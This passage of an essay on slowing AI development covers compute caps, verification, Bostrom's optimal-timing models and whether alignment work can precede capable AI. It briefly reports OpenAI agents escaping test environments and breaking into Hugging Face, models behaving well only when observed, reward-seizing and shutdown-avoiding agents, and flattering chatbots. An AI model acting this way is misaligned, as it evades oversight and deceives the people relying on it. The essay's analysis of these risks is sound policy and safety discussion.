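where L is research labor and C is the computing power available for research. Putting off a training run reduces neither. The company can go on testing ideas in the meantime, perhaps on the very chips it had set aside, and when training starts in January it can use everything learned since November. The resulting model comes later but is better than the one the company would have trained in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

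Moving people out of capabilities research reduces L. By this formula, a company that lost a tenth of its research labor would make software progress about 6 percent more slowly. Restricting computing power can slow progress much more. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. The formula implies that this would slow software progress by about 42 percent even if research labor stayed the same. Labor would fall too, because AI researchers run on those chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

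Gould and Bostock point out that none of Amodei's mechanisms provides the "extra year or two" that he says would make a large difference. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer extremely small. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. Even if every wait lasted the full 14 days, the total would be 84 days.

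Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is when measured against rivals, since it is half of a three-month lead. But a company can give up that much of its lead and hardly change the date for everyone else.

The figures in the table are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. Only some of the model's inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025 the group made its median forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, mostly because it had improved the model and less because of new evidence. That change is larger than any delay in the table.

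A company can also do more safety work without moving the date. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that takes computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from capabilities research. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same schedule, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point, even under the best rule Gan tested. As in Gan's earlier model, the result depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is. The model also limits how long anyone may delay a capability, so the result is not evidence against a delay of many years.

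### Rivals

The usual defense of premise 2 is that rivals will not wait, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it develops AI quickly itself, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely by the company's own estimate.

Every company that trusts itself more than its competitors can reason this way, and their combined decisions set the date that each of them treats as fixed. This explains why companies do not stop alone, but it is no reason to think that a rule binding all of them would fail. Amodei asks for such a rule.

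China is harder to deal with because American law doesn't apply there. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei puts less weight on an agreement and appears to think a domestic slowdown can achieve most of the reduction in risk.

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind because its lasting advantage is in chips. It has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, then keep level using only part of its chips. Parrack says this could go wrong if China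 pools its computing power when American companies cannot, or if export controls on chips fail.

The lead may also be less valuable than it looks. Parrack notes that the American laboratories are not on course to protect their models against theft by a foreign state. If Chinese agents can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gains the United States very little, and spending some months on security could leave it with a larger lead. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

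These replies support a delay of perhaps a year. A decade-long delay would require China to take part. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Algorithms and overhang

A government that wants to delay AI has to restrict something it can measure, and progress may then come from something it did not restrict. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws in several countries assumed that capability comes from larger and larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A rule that limited only pretraining would not limit the gains from these methods.

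The same difficulty affects a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggests common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They still think the limits would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing AI development.

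Better algorithms can also bring the date forward without anyone buying more chips, and AI now does part of the work of finding them. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Using AI for this research makes the date less predictable but may also make it easier to control. Nobody can ration human researchers' ideas, but AI researchers need chips, so a limit on computing power for research restricts them as well as their experiments.

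Another worry is overhang, the unused computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Suppose the world stops training stronger models for three years while the stock of chips doubles every year. When the pause ends, developers can train with eight times as much computing power and may have three years of untested ideas. The AI Futures Project compares the idle chips to dry tinder. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, suspects that if powerful AI arrives late, the final stage of development will be extremely fast because so much computing power will have accumulated.

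Overhang does not usually cancel a delay. If a three-year pause leads to a jump that saves two years, the threshold still comes one year later. But developers pass through the last and most dangerous stages faster, with less time to study systems that resemble the final one. Even a steady cap has this problem to some extent. The AI Futures Project says a cap adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, while extra time is worth most near the end, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with alignment. People could avoid a large overhang by making fewer chips or by easing the limits gradually. In *AI 2040*, the group proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to deter either country from using its idle chips to race ahead if the agreement collapses.

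Some opponents of a pause fear that it would stall AI progress rather than lead to a sudden jump. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that heavy investment drives AI in the short run and that investors frighten easily. A pause would break the momentum, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to push AI forward. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts that people would take very long to restart something so valuable. If wolajacy is right, a pause may be a mistake, but the date is not fixed, because a single interruption could postpone it by decades.

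### Law and politics

Companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. A government can remove this obstacle by exempting these pacts or by ordering the slowdown itself. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already, with little preparation, require its companies to pace development, though some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress.

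The companies' support for regulation also makes people suspicious. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of this before. The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and embedded evaluators would burden a new competitor more than a company the size of Anthropic. It matters for how to write the law and whom it should cover, but a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would slow the leaders whatever their motives for supporting it.

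Vague proposals make the politics worse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes in worse conditions, and finds pacing more promising. But Leicht says nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack its supporters for policies those supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that no real policy would deliver.

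### Checking that others comply

An agreement to slow down will not last if each side suspects the other of cheating. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing, except switching off the chips, requires a trustworthy account of what companies do with their computers. The waiting period requires one too, because a company could appear to obey it while using the forbidden model for research on unmonitored chips.

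The longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026), explains how to produce such an account. A company would log every job on its chips, recording details such as who ran it, for how long and on what data. It would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but think additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, which is still far below the 64 percent in the example.

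Checking another country is harder, since a state can tamper with equipment or hide a data center. The AI Futures Project recommends attaching devices to the hardware, such as taps on the network connections between chips, and taking early steps to limit computing power outside any agreement. These tools must be developed before anyone can rely on them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organization RAND also advises the United States to build technology for verifying possible agreements. Toda's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on decades of experience with arms control, much of it between governments that did not trust each other.

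Experience with pausing research is mixed. In 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and most of the experiments resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The pause needed no treaty or inspectors, but it lasted less than a year and involved a small academic field with little money at stake.

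Restraint over nuclear weapons has lasted much longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections helped, along with pressure and security guarantees from the great powers. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for years afterwards.

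Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centers full of chips that only a few companies can make. For now, that makes it harder to hide than a biological weapons program, which people can hide in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and closer to uranium enrichment, which takes large, specialized plants. Better algorithms could change that by letting developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

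## If the date can be moved, how long is it worth waiting?

If governments could enforce a delay, they would still have to decide how long it should last. MIRI would wait for as long as it takes to solve alignment. But people would die during the delay, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the danger of launching too soon.

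### The surgery analogy

Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them. If the operation succeeds, they gain many years. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, but every day of waiting carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack.

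In the analogy, the patient stands for everyone now alive, and the disease stands for aging and every other cause of death. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could find treatments to prevent most of these deaths.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might be born later count too, so extinction is far worse because it prevents all their lives. He took the impersonal view in his best-known earlier work on extinction but leaves it out of this analysis.

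His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the higher life expectancy when

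(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. A gamble can also raise life expectancy without being acceptable. A 1 in 35 chance of living 1,400 years, and otherwise dying immediately, gives the same life expectancy as a certain 40 years, but very few people would take it.

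A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the arithmetic is the same if AI is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, an outcome most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level.

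### Waiting for the risk to fall

People could also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Let m_0 be the annual death rate before launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m_1 the rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. Let p_0 be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. After t years the risk is

p(t) = p_0 e^(−rt).

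A person alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m_0 t))/m_0 + e^(−m_0 t) × (1 − p(t))/m_1

more years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and r is 0.1. Another year of research removes about 5 percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay costs only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and those who die waiting lose a better chance of a long life. The gain and the loss balance when the risk reaches

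(m_0 − m_1)/(r + m_0).

Waiting pays while the risk is above this threshold. The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the corresponding date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p_0(m_0 + r)/(m_0 − m_1)].

For the starting risk, 50 percent is a figure that some experts actually believe. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about that level. The formulas then give these results:

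| Rate of safety progress (r, per year) | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait | Life expectancy with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 1,190 years |
| 0.1 | 19.4% | 9.5 years | 900 years |
| 0.01 | 69.4% | None | 700 years |

Bostrom's own tables express progress as an annual percentage cut, so his figures differ slightly. A cut of 50 percent a year corresponds to an r of 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years, and a cut of 10 percent corresponds to a wait of 9.4 years.

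In the slowest case, a year of research removes only half a percentage point of risk, which is not enough to outweigh the year's deaths, so people gain nothing by waiting. An early launch is also better when progress is very fast, because there is soon little risk left to remove. If research cut the risk by 99 percent a year, the best wait would be about 12 months. The best wait is longest at rates in between. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it peaks at only 9.6 years, when r is about 0.08.

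Researchers have not solved alignment by any of these launch dates. When r is 0.1, people wait until about a fifth of those now alive have died of other causes, then launch with almost a one in five chance that everyone dies. A proponent of the strong form of the deadline argument would reject this launch, but in Bostrom's model a longer wait would lose more life than it saved.

Nobody has measured r. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help. For the risk to fall from 50 to 5 percent in two years, r would have to be about 1.15, more than twice the fastest rate in the table.

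### What people want from a longer life

The model so far treats a year of life in the distant future as worth the same as next year. Bostrom then changes this in three steps. He discounts later years by 3 percent a year, then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and finally lets extra years count for less in a life that is already long. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best waits are:

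| Assumptions | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 3.9 years | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years discounted | 3.9 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | 3.2 years | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years also count for less in a long life | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years of life greatly reduces the value of a successful launch, which gives people more reason to be careful. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 years at today's value, and 40 more years are worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much.

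These choices hardly matter if safety research moves quickly, but if it moves slowly, they can change the answer from launching today to waiting a generation. So the claim that slow progress favors an early launch depends on how much people value living for centuries.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the simple model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and r at 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and should prefer earlier dates, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would launch sooner. He thinks the effect of people caring about their relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents want a later date for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their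 grandparents' sake.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore separates the time before the system is ready from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

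In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and until then research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. Once it is ready, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. In total, it falls by 23 percent over the five years before the system is ready and by 30 percent in the first 3.6 months after. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when the yearly reduction drops to 5 percent.

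In this scenario, the best plan would be to skip the five early years, if people could, then pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The motto doesn't hold for every starting risk, since with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best launch date in the same scenario is more than seven years away.

The rates in these scenarios are assumptions, and the strategy works only if developers stop when they reach the harbor. Hurrying there continues the race that makes stopping difficult. A lead of a few months might cover the 3.6-month stage but not the year that follows.

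The model also assumes that only the launch is dangerous. A system can do harm while people are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environments. Lifland would stop much earlier, pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

In another version of the model, people test the finished system and choose the launch date based on the results. At first they know only that its risk is one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. One pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20 percent, and one failure raises it to about 80. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause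 from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The model doesn't account for misaligned systems that behave well only when observed, which would pass more often than their risk implies.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists over a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or into military programs if the rules exempt national security. A pause also leaves the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and an overhang may build up. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control that pushes society toward totalitarianism. The pause might also never end, because the people in charge could always find a reason to extend it.

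The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and a worldwide ban also needs strict enforcement. But no company's lead would cover the waits of five or ten years in the first table, so waiting that long would probably require the kinds of pause that worry Bostrom most.

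One reader objected that much of the list describes pauses that fail. If development continues in secret, for instance, the world has not paused. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the list to argue that a successful pause would be bad. But a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the chance that it will fail. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

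### A single launch and a single cure

In the models, superintelligence starts on one date and the world is either saved or destroyed. Bostrom acknowledges that it may instead arrive through many small advances and deployments, but thinks the same considerations would apply. They would apply less neatly if people could stop partway. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) explains a model by the economist Charles Jones in which they can. People switch AI on, enjoy faster economic growth while accepting some risk of extinction each year, and later shut it down for good. The total risk depends on how long they run the AI. At 1 percent a year, for example, it reaches about 33 percent after 40 years.

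Superintelligence is also the only source of very long lives in Bostrom's main calculations. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the example with r at 0.1 would rise from 9.5 to 15.6 years. Bostrom considers a sudden fall in death rates before the launch and finds that it makes longer waits worthwhile. But as another reader complained, he never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom answered that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress has been slow so far.

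### People who are not yet born

On an impersonal view, the deaths of individuals during a wait matter much less than whether humanity survives. Bostrom cites a simple model that Binder published in 2021. In it, humanity faces a background risk of extinction every year from dangers such as nuclear war, and a successful launch removes that risk. Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background risk. For example, if the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 81 percent in a year, the proportional improvement is 1.25 percent. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the improvement is larger than the risk, so under this rule people should keep waiting.

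If b is the background risk and the danger of launching falls at rate r as before, Binder's rule is to launch when that danger reaches

b/(r + b).

This is nearly Bostrom's threshold, with the risk of extinction in place of an individual's risk of dying. The risk of extinction is much smaller, so the waits are much longer. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a background risk from other causes of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 11 years when r is 0.5, 39 years when r is 0.1, and 170 years when r is 0.01. Bostrom's model allows no wait in that last case. These figures depend heavily on the background risk. If it is 1 percent a year, the best wait when r is 0.1 falls from 39 years to 17.

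Even a little concern for future people makes Bostrom's optimal wait much longer. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the wait for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the purely self-interested wait is 8 months. The sacrifice extends the wait to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. These people would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

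### Häggström's critique

Olle Häggström says Bostrom's work was a major influence on him, but he finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If readers object to the conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are also responsible for which questions they answer first, particularly when a catastrophe could prevent them from reaching the others.

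He also doubts that the models describe what living people want. Many people care about what happens after they die, and he expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

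Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers online. He said that in the surgery analogy the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can inform it. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up, he agreed this was plausible.

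## Can alignment be solved separately from building capable AI?

Delaying capable AI helps only if researchers can use the time to make progress on alignment. Bostrom assumes in his models that they can. Under Premise 3, they can even finish solving alignment before the AI that needs it exists.

Separability can mean three things. Conceptual separability means that there is a clear line between making an AI system capable and making it aligned. Temporal separability means that researchers can do the alignment work before dangerous systems exist. Practical separability means that they can advance alignment without also advancing capability. One kind can hold without another. For example, an athlete's strength and speed are conceptually separate, but a lot of training improves both.

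### Where the line runs

The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* argues that the distinction between alignment and capability is fuzzy. For example, a chess program that wins more games is more capable, but it also seems better aligned, because its programmer wants it to win. One reader replied that the distinction is not fuzzy at all if alignment means only methods that keep working after AI has become much more capable than people.

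The chess program is less puzzling if alignment concerns what a system pursues. A program that tries to win but loses is then aligned, only weak. The agent that missed the coin was misaligned because it pursued something other than the coin, even though it was capable.

Research is harder to divide into alignment work and capabilities work. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A technique for reading a neural network's internal workings might help one researcher catch a model deceiving its users and help another find out why a model fails at arithmetic.

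Richard Ngo has said that the distinction between alignment and capability work can help an individual choose a project, but that society cannot organize itself around it, because even people who work on AI safety disagree about which work counts as which. He compared alignment researchers to renewable energy researchers, who would never get anything done if they had to show that their own work emitted no carbon. Someone in the same discussion replied that the two kinds of work still differ, because finishing capability too early might do harm, while finishing alignment too early does not.

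Ngo's point is a problem for any rule that restricts capabilities research but exempts alignment research, such as a cap on computing power, because somebody has to classify every project. It is less of a problem for premise 3, which can hold despite some disagreement about labels as long as a system's abilities and its goals are different things.

### Theory before the machine

MIRI's mathematical program was the most deliberate attempt to do alignment work before capable AI exists. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conceded that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system is difficult or impossible to begin without a working design. But they thought researchers could already study exactly what problem such a system has to solve, even if they couldn't explain why a particular design solves it until that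 design existed.

MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must be a hoax, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, and moves in chess don't. The automaton was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for any real computer to search, but the method gave programmers something to approximate. According to MIRI, it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion.

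MIRI's researchers looked for similar gaps in the theory of AI by asking what they would be unable to solve even if the problem were much easier. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. They know in principle how to program it to maximize a score. It can consider every hypothesis about where the score comes from and take the actions that lead to the highest score. But it may then seize control of the scoring mechanism and make no diamond.

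A program that really makes diamond has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep track of them if it later discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write this program, even with unlimited computing power.

Another of MIRI's problems is how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its off switch, but has no reason to prevent people from pressing it or to trick them into pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein knew of only a partial solution.

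MIRI had a reason to expect answers to such questions to transfer to whatever AI people eventually built. Any system that acts effectively in the world has to do something like modeling it, predicting the results of different actions and ranking them. MIRI also cited precedents. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before there were modern computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on foundations that AI researchers still use. But MIRI picked these examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how often theory developed before the technology turns out to be useless.

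The results disappointed MIRI's leaders. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that there had been little progress, "including at MIRI", relative to what is needed to align smarter-than-human systems. The group doing the mathematical work left the institute that June, according to MIRI (2024). By then, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the group, had become even more doubtful that its work would produce results in time.

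That judgment is about speed and leaves open whether the theory was mistaken. Critics sometimes cite a harsher one from MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), where Soares wrote that a project had "largely failed". But he was describing unpublished research, begun in 2017, that sought a way to build AI without the usual methods of training neural networks. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying ideas.

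Opinions differ even inside MIRI. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said, speaking personally, that the mathematical team had been a clear success and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they shared an assumption that Einstein later dropped.

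### Work that cannot be hurried

Soares argues for starting early because, although more people can speed up some research, other research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. This argument does not depend on how well MIRI's own work went.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose aligning powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

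If N people work on the five-year pieces while others work on the long ones, the whole project takes about

max(25, 900/N)

years. With 36 people, the parallel work also takes 25 years. Hiring more than that brings the end no closer.

If powerful AI is 26 years away, researchers in this example have just enough time. A discovery that brings it forward by two years leaves them two years short, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects a common defense of capabilities research, that it advances alignment more than it advances capability. He thinks such research usually speeds up the parallel work, which isn't the bottleneck.

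This also affects the earlier example in which alignment needs ten years and the threshold is six years away. Working 1.67 times as fast would close that gap, but if the ten years of work consist of steps that must be done in order, it may be impossible to reach that speed with any amount of money or staff.

Soares thinks observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts is mostly serial. Scientific fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learns enough from those ideas to see past them. If alignment needs that to happen three times, a huge effort in the last five years before the deadline won't be enough.

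Nobody has shown that alignment requires a sequence of ideas that would take 25 years to work through. The reader who defended theoretical work pointed out that Einstein, Newton and Darwin made great conceptual advances that looked sudden to everyone else. Darwin is an awkward example because he had worked on his theory for about 20 years before publishing it. AI might also get through a sequence of ideas faster than people can, if researchers could trust its work.

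### Learning from weaker systems

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that progress on alignment comes from feedback loops rather than early theory. In these loops, researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in AI development would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought people could already align fairly well.

Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they produced theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work did very little to help align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, but only once the network exists.

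The comparison with the years before 2020 has problems. Far fewer people worked on alignment then, which could explain much of the slow progress. Researchers in a pause would also still have GPT-4 to experiment on, so they would keep getting feedback, though from an aging model. And the early period produced at least one important method. In 2017, researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people which of two short clips showed better behavior, and developers later trained chatbots in much the same way.

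Still, few people advocate working on alignment without any experiments. Ngo said that expecting the world to solve alignment that way was like asking medieval theologians to find the correct theory of physics.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a stronger objection in 2023. TechSpot reported that he compared asking about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his expectation that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people but does not think they will wipe out humanity, so his comparison also relies on rejecting premise 4.

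LeCun told Time that explaining how engineers made turbojets safe would take complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics. The magazine added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to modern aviation safety. Thermodynamics dates from the nineteenth century, so engineers had some of the theory they needed before they had the jet engine. But much of that theory came from people trying to understand steam engines. This history suggests that work on earlier machines can prepare people for later ones, but it offers less support for developing theory without any machine.

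LeCun's comparison also fits less well than it once did. He said that nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system, and today's designs may not lead to one. But by 2026 researchers could study the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, which were closer to an engine on a test bench than anything available in 2023.

Amodei has a similar reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

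Belrose and Amodei both object to pausing at GPT-4, but for nearly opposite reasons. Belrose thought the models of 2023 had taught researchers a great deal about alignment. If Amodei is right, much of that progress came from systems too weak to show the faults that matter most.

The bacteria comparison goes too far. Models from before 2023 already flattered their users, and the agent that learned the wrong goal was much simpler than a chatbot. Both faults were worth studying early. Amodei also runs a company that would have had to stop work, although this doesn't make him wrong about what researchers could have learned. The evidence fits the more modest claim that a year of research is worth more when the available models are closer to the dangerous ones.

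### A method that served both ends

A language model straight out of pretraining continues text. If someone types a question, it may answer or add more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. They then train a second model to predict these choices, use its scores as rewards, and adjust the language model until its answers score well.

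RLHF is alignment work, because it makes a model more inclined to do what its users want. It also made language models much easier to sell, since ordinary people could now use abilities that had been hard to draw out. The AI safety company Conjecture argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that people who fear a catastrophe should demand overwhelming evidence before doing work that also speeds up AI.

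Conjecture was answering Paul Christiano, who had defended research on RLHF. He thought RLHF had made little difference to the companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought somebody would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable, and that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up abruptly.

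Conjecture replied that obvious ideas can go unused for years. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew that a model answers better when it reasons step by step, but the technique took a few years to become widely known. Conjecture thinks that this delay slowed progress, and that even a small gain made early can bring the deadline much closer.

The size of this effect depends on what the gain changes. If capability grows exponentially at rate g, and a discovery multiplies it once by k, the threshold arrives earlier by

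(ln k)/g.

If capability doubles every year, a single gain of 10 percent brings the deadline about seven weeks closer, whether the gain comes early or late. A discovery has a larger effect if it raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting investors. Growth that is 10 percent faster would shorten a ten-year wait to about nine years. Conjecture notes that AI researchers faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a product like ChatGPT would have appeared at nearly the same time without RLHF, and neither side has shown whether it would.

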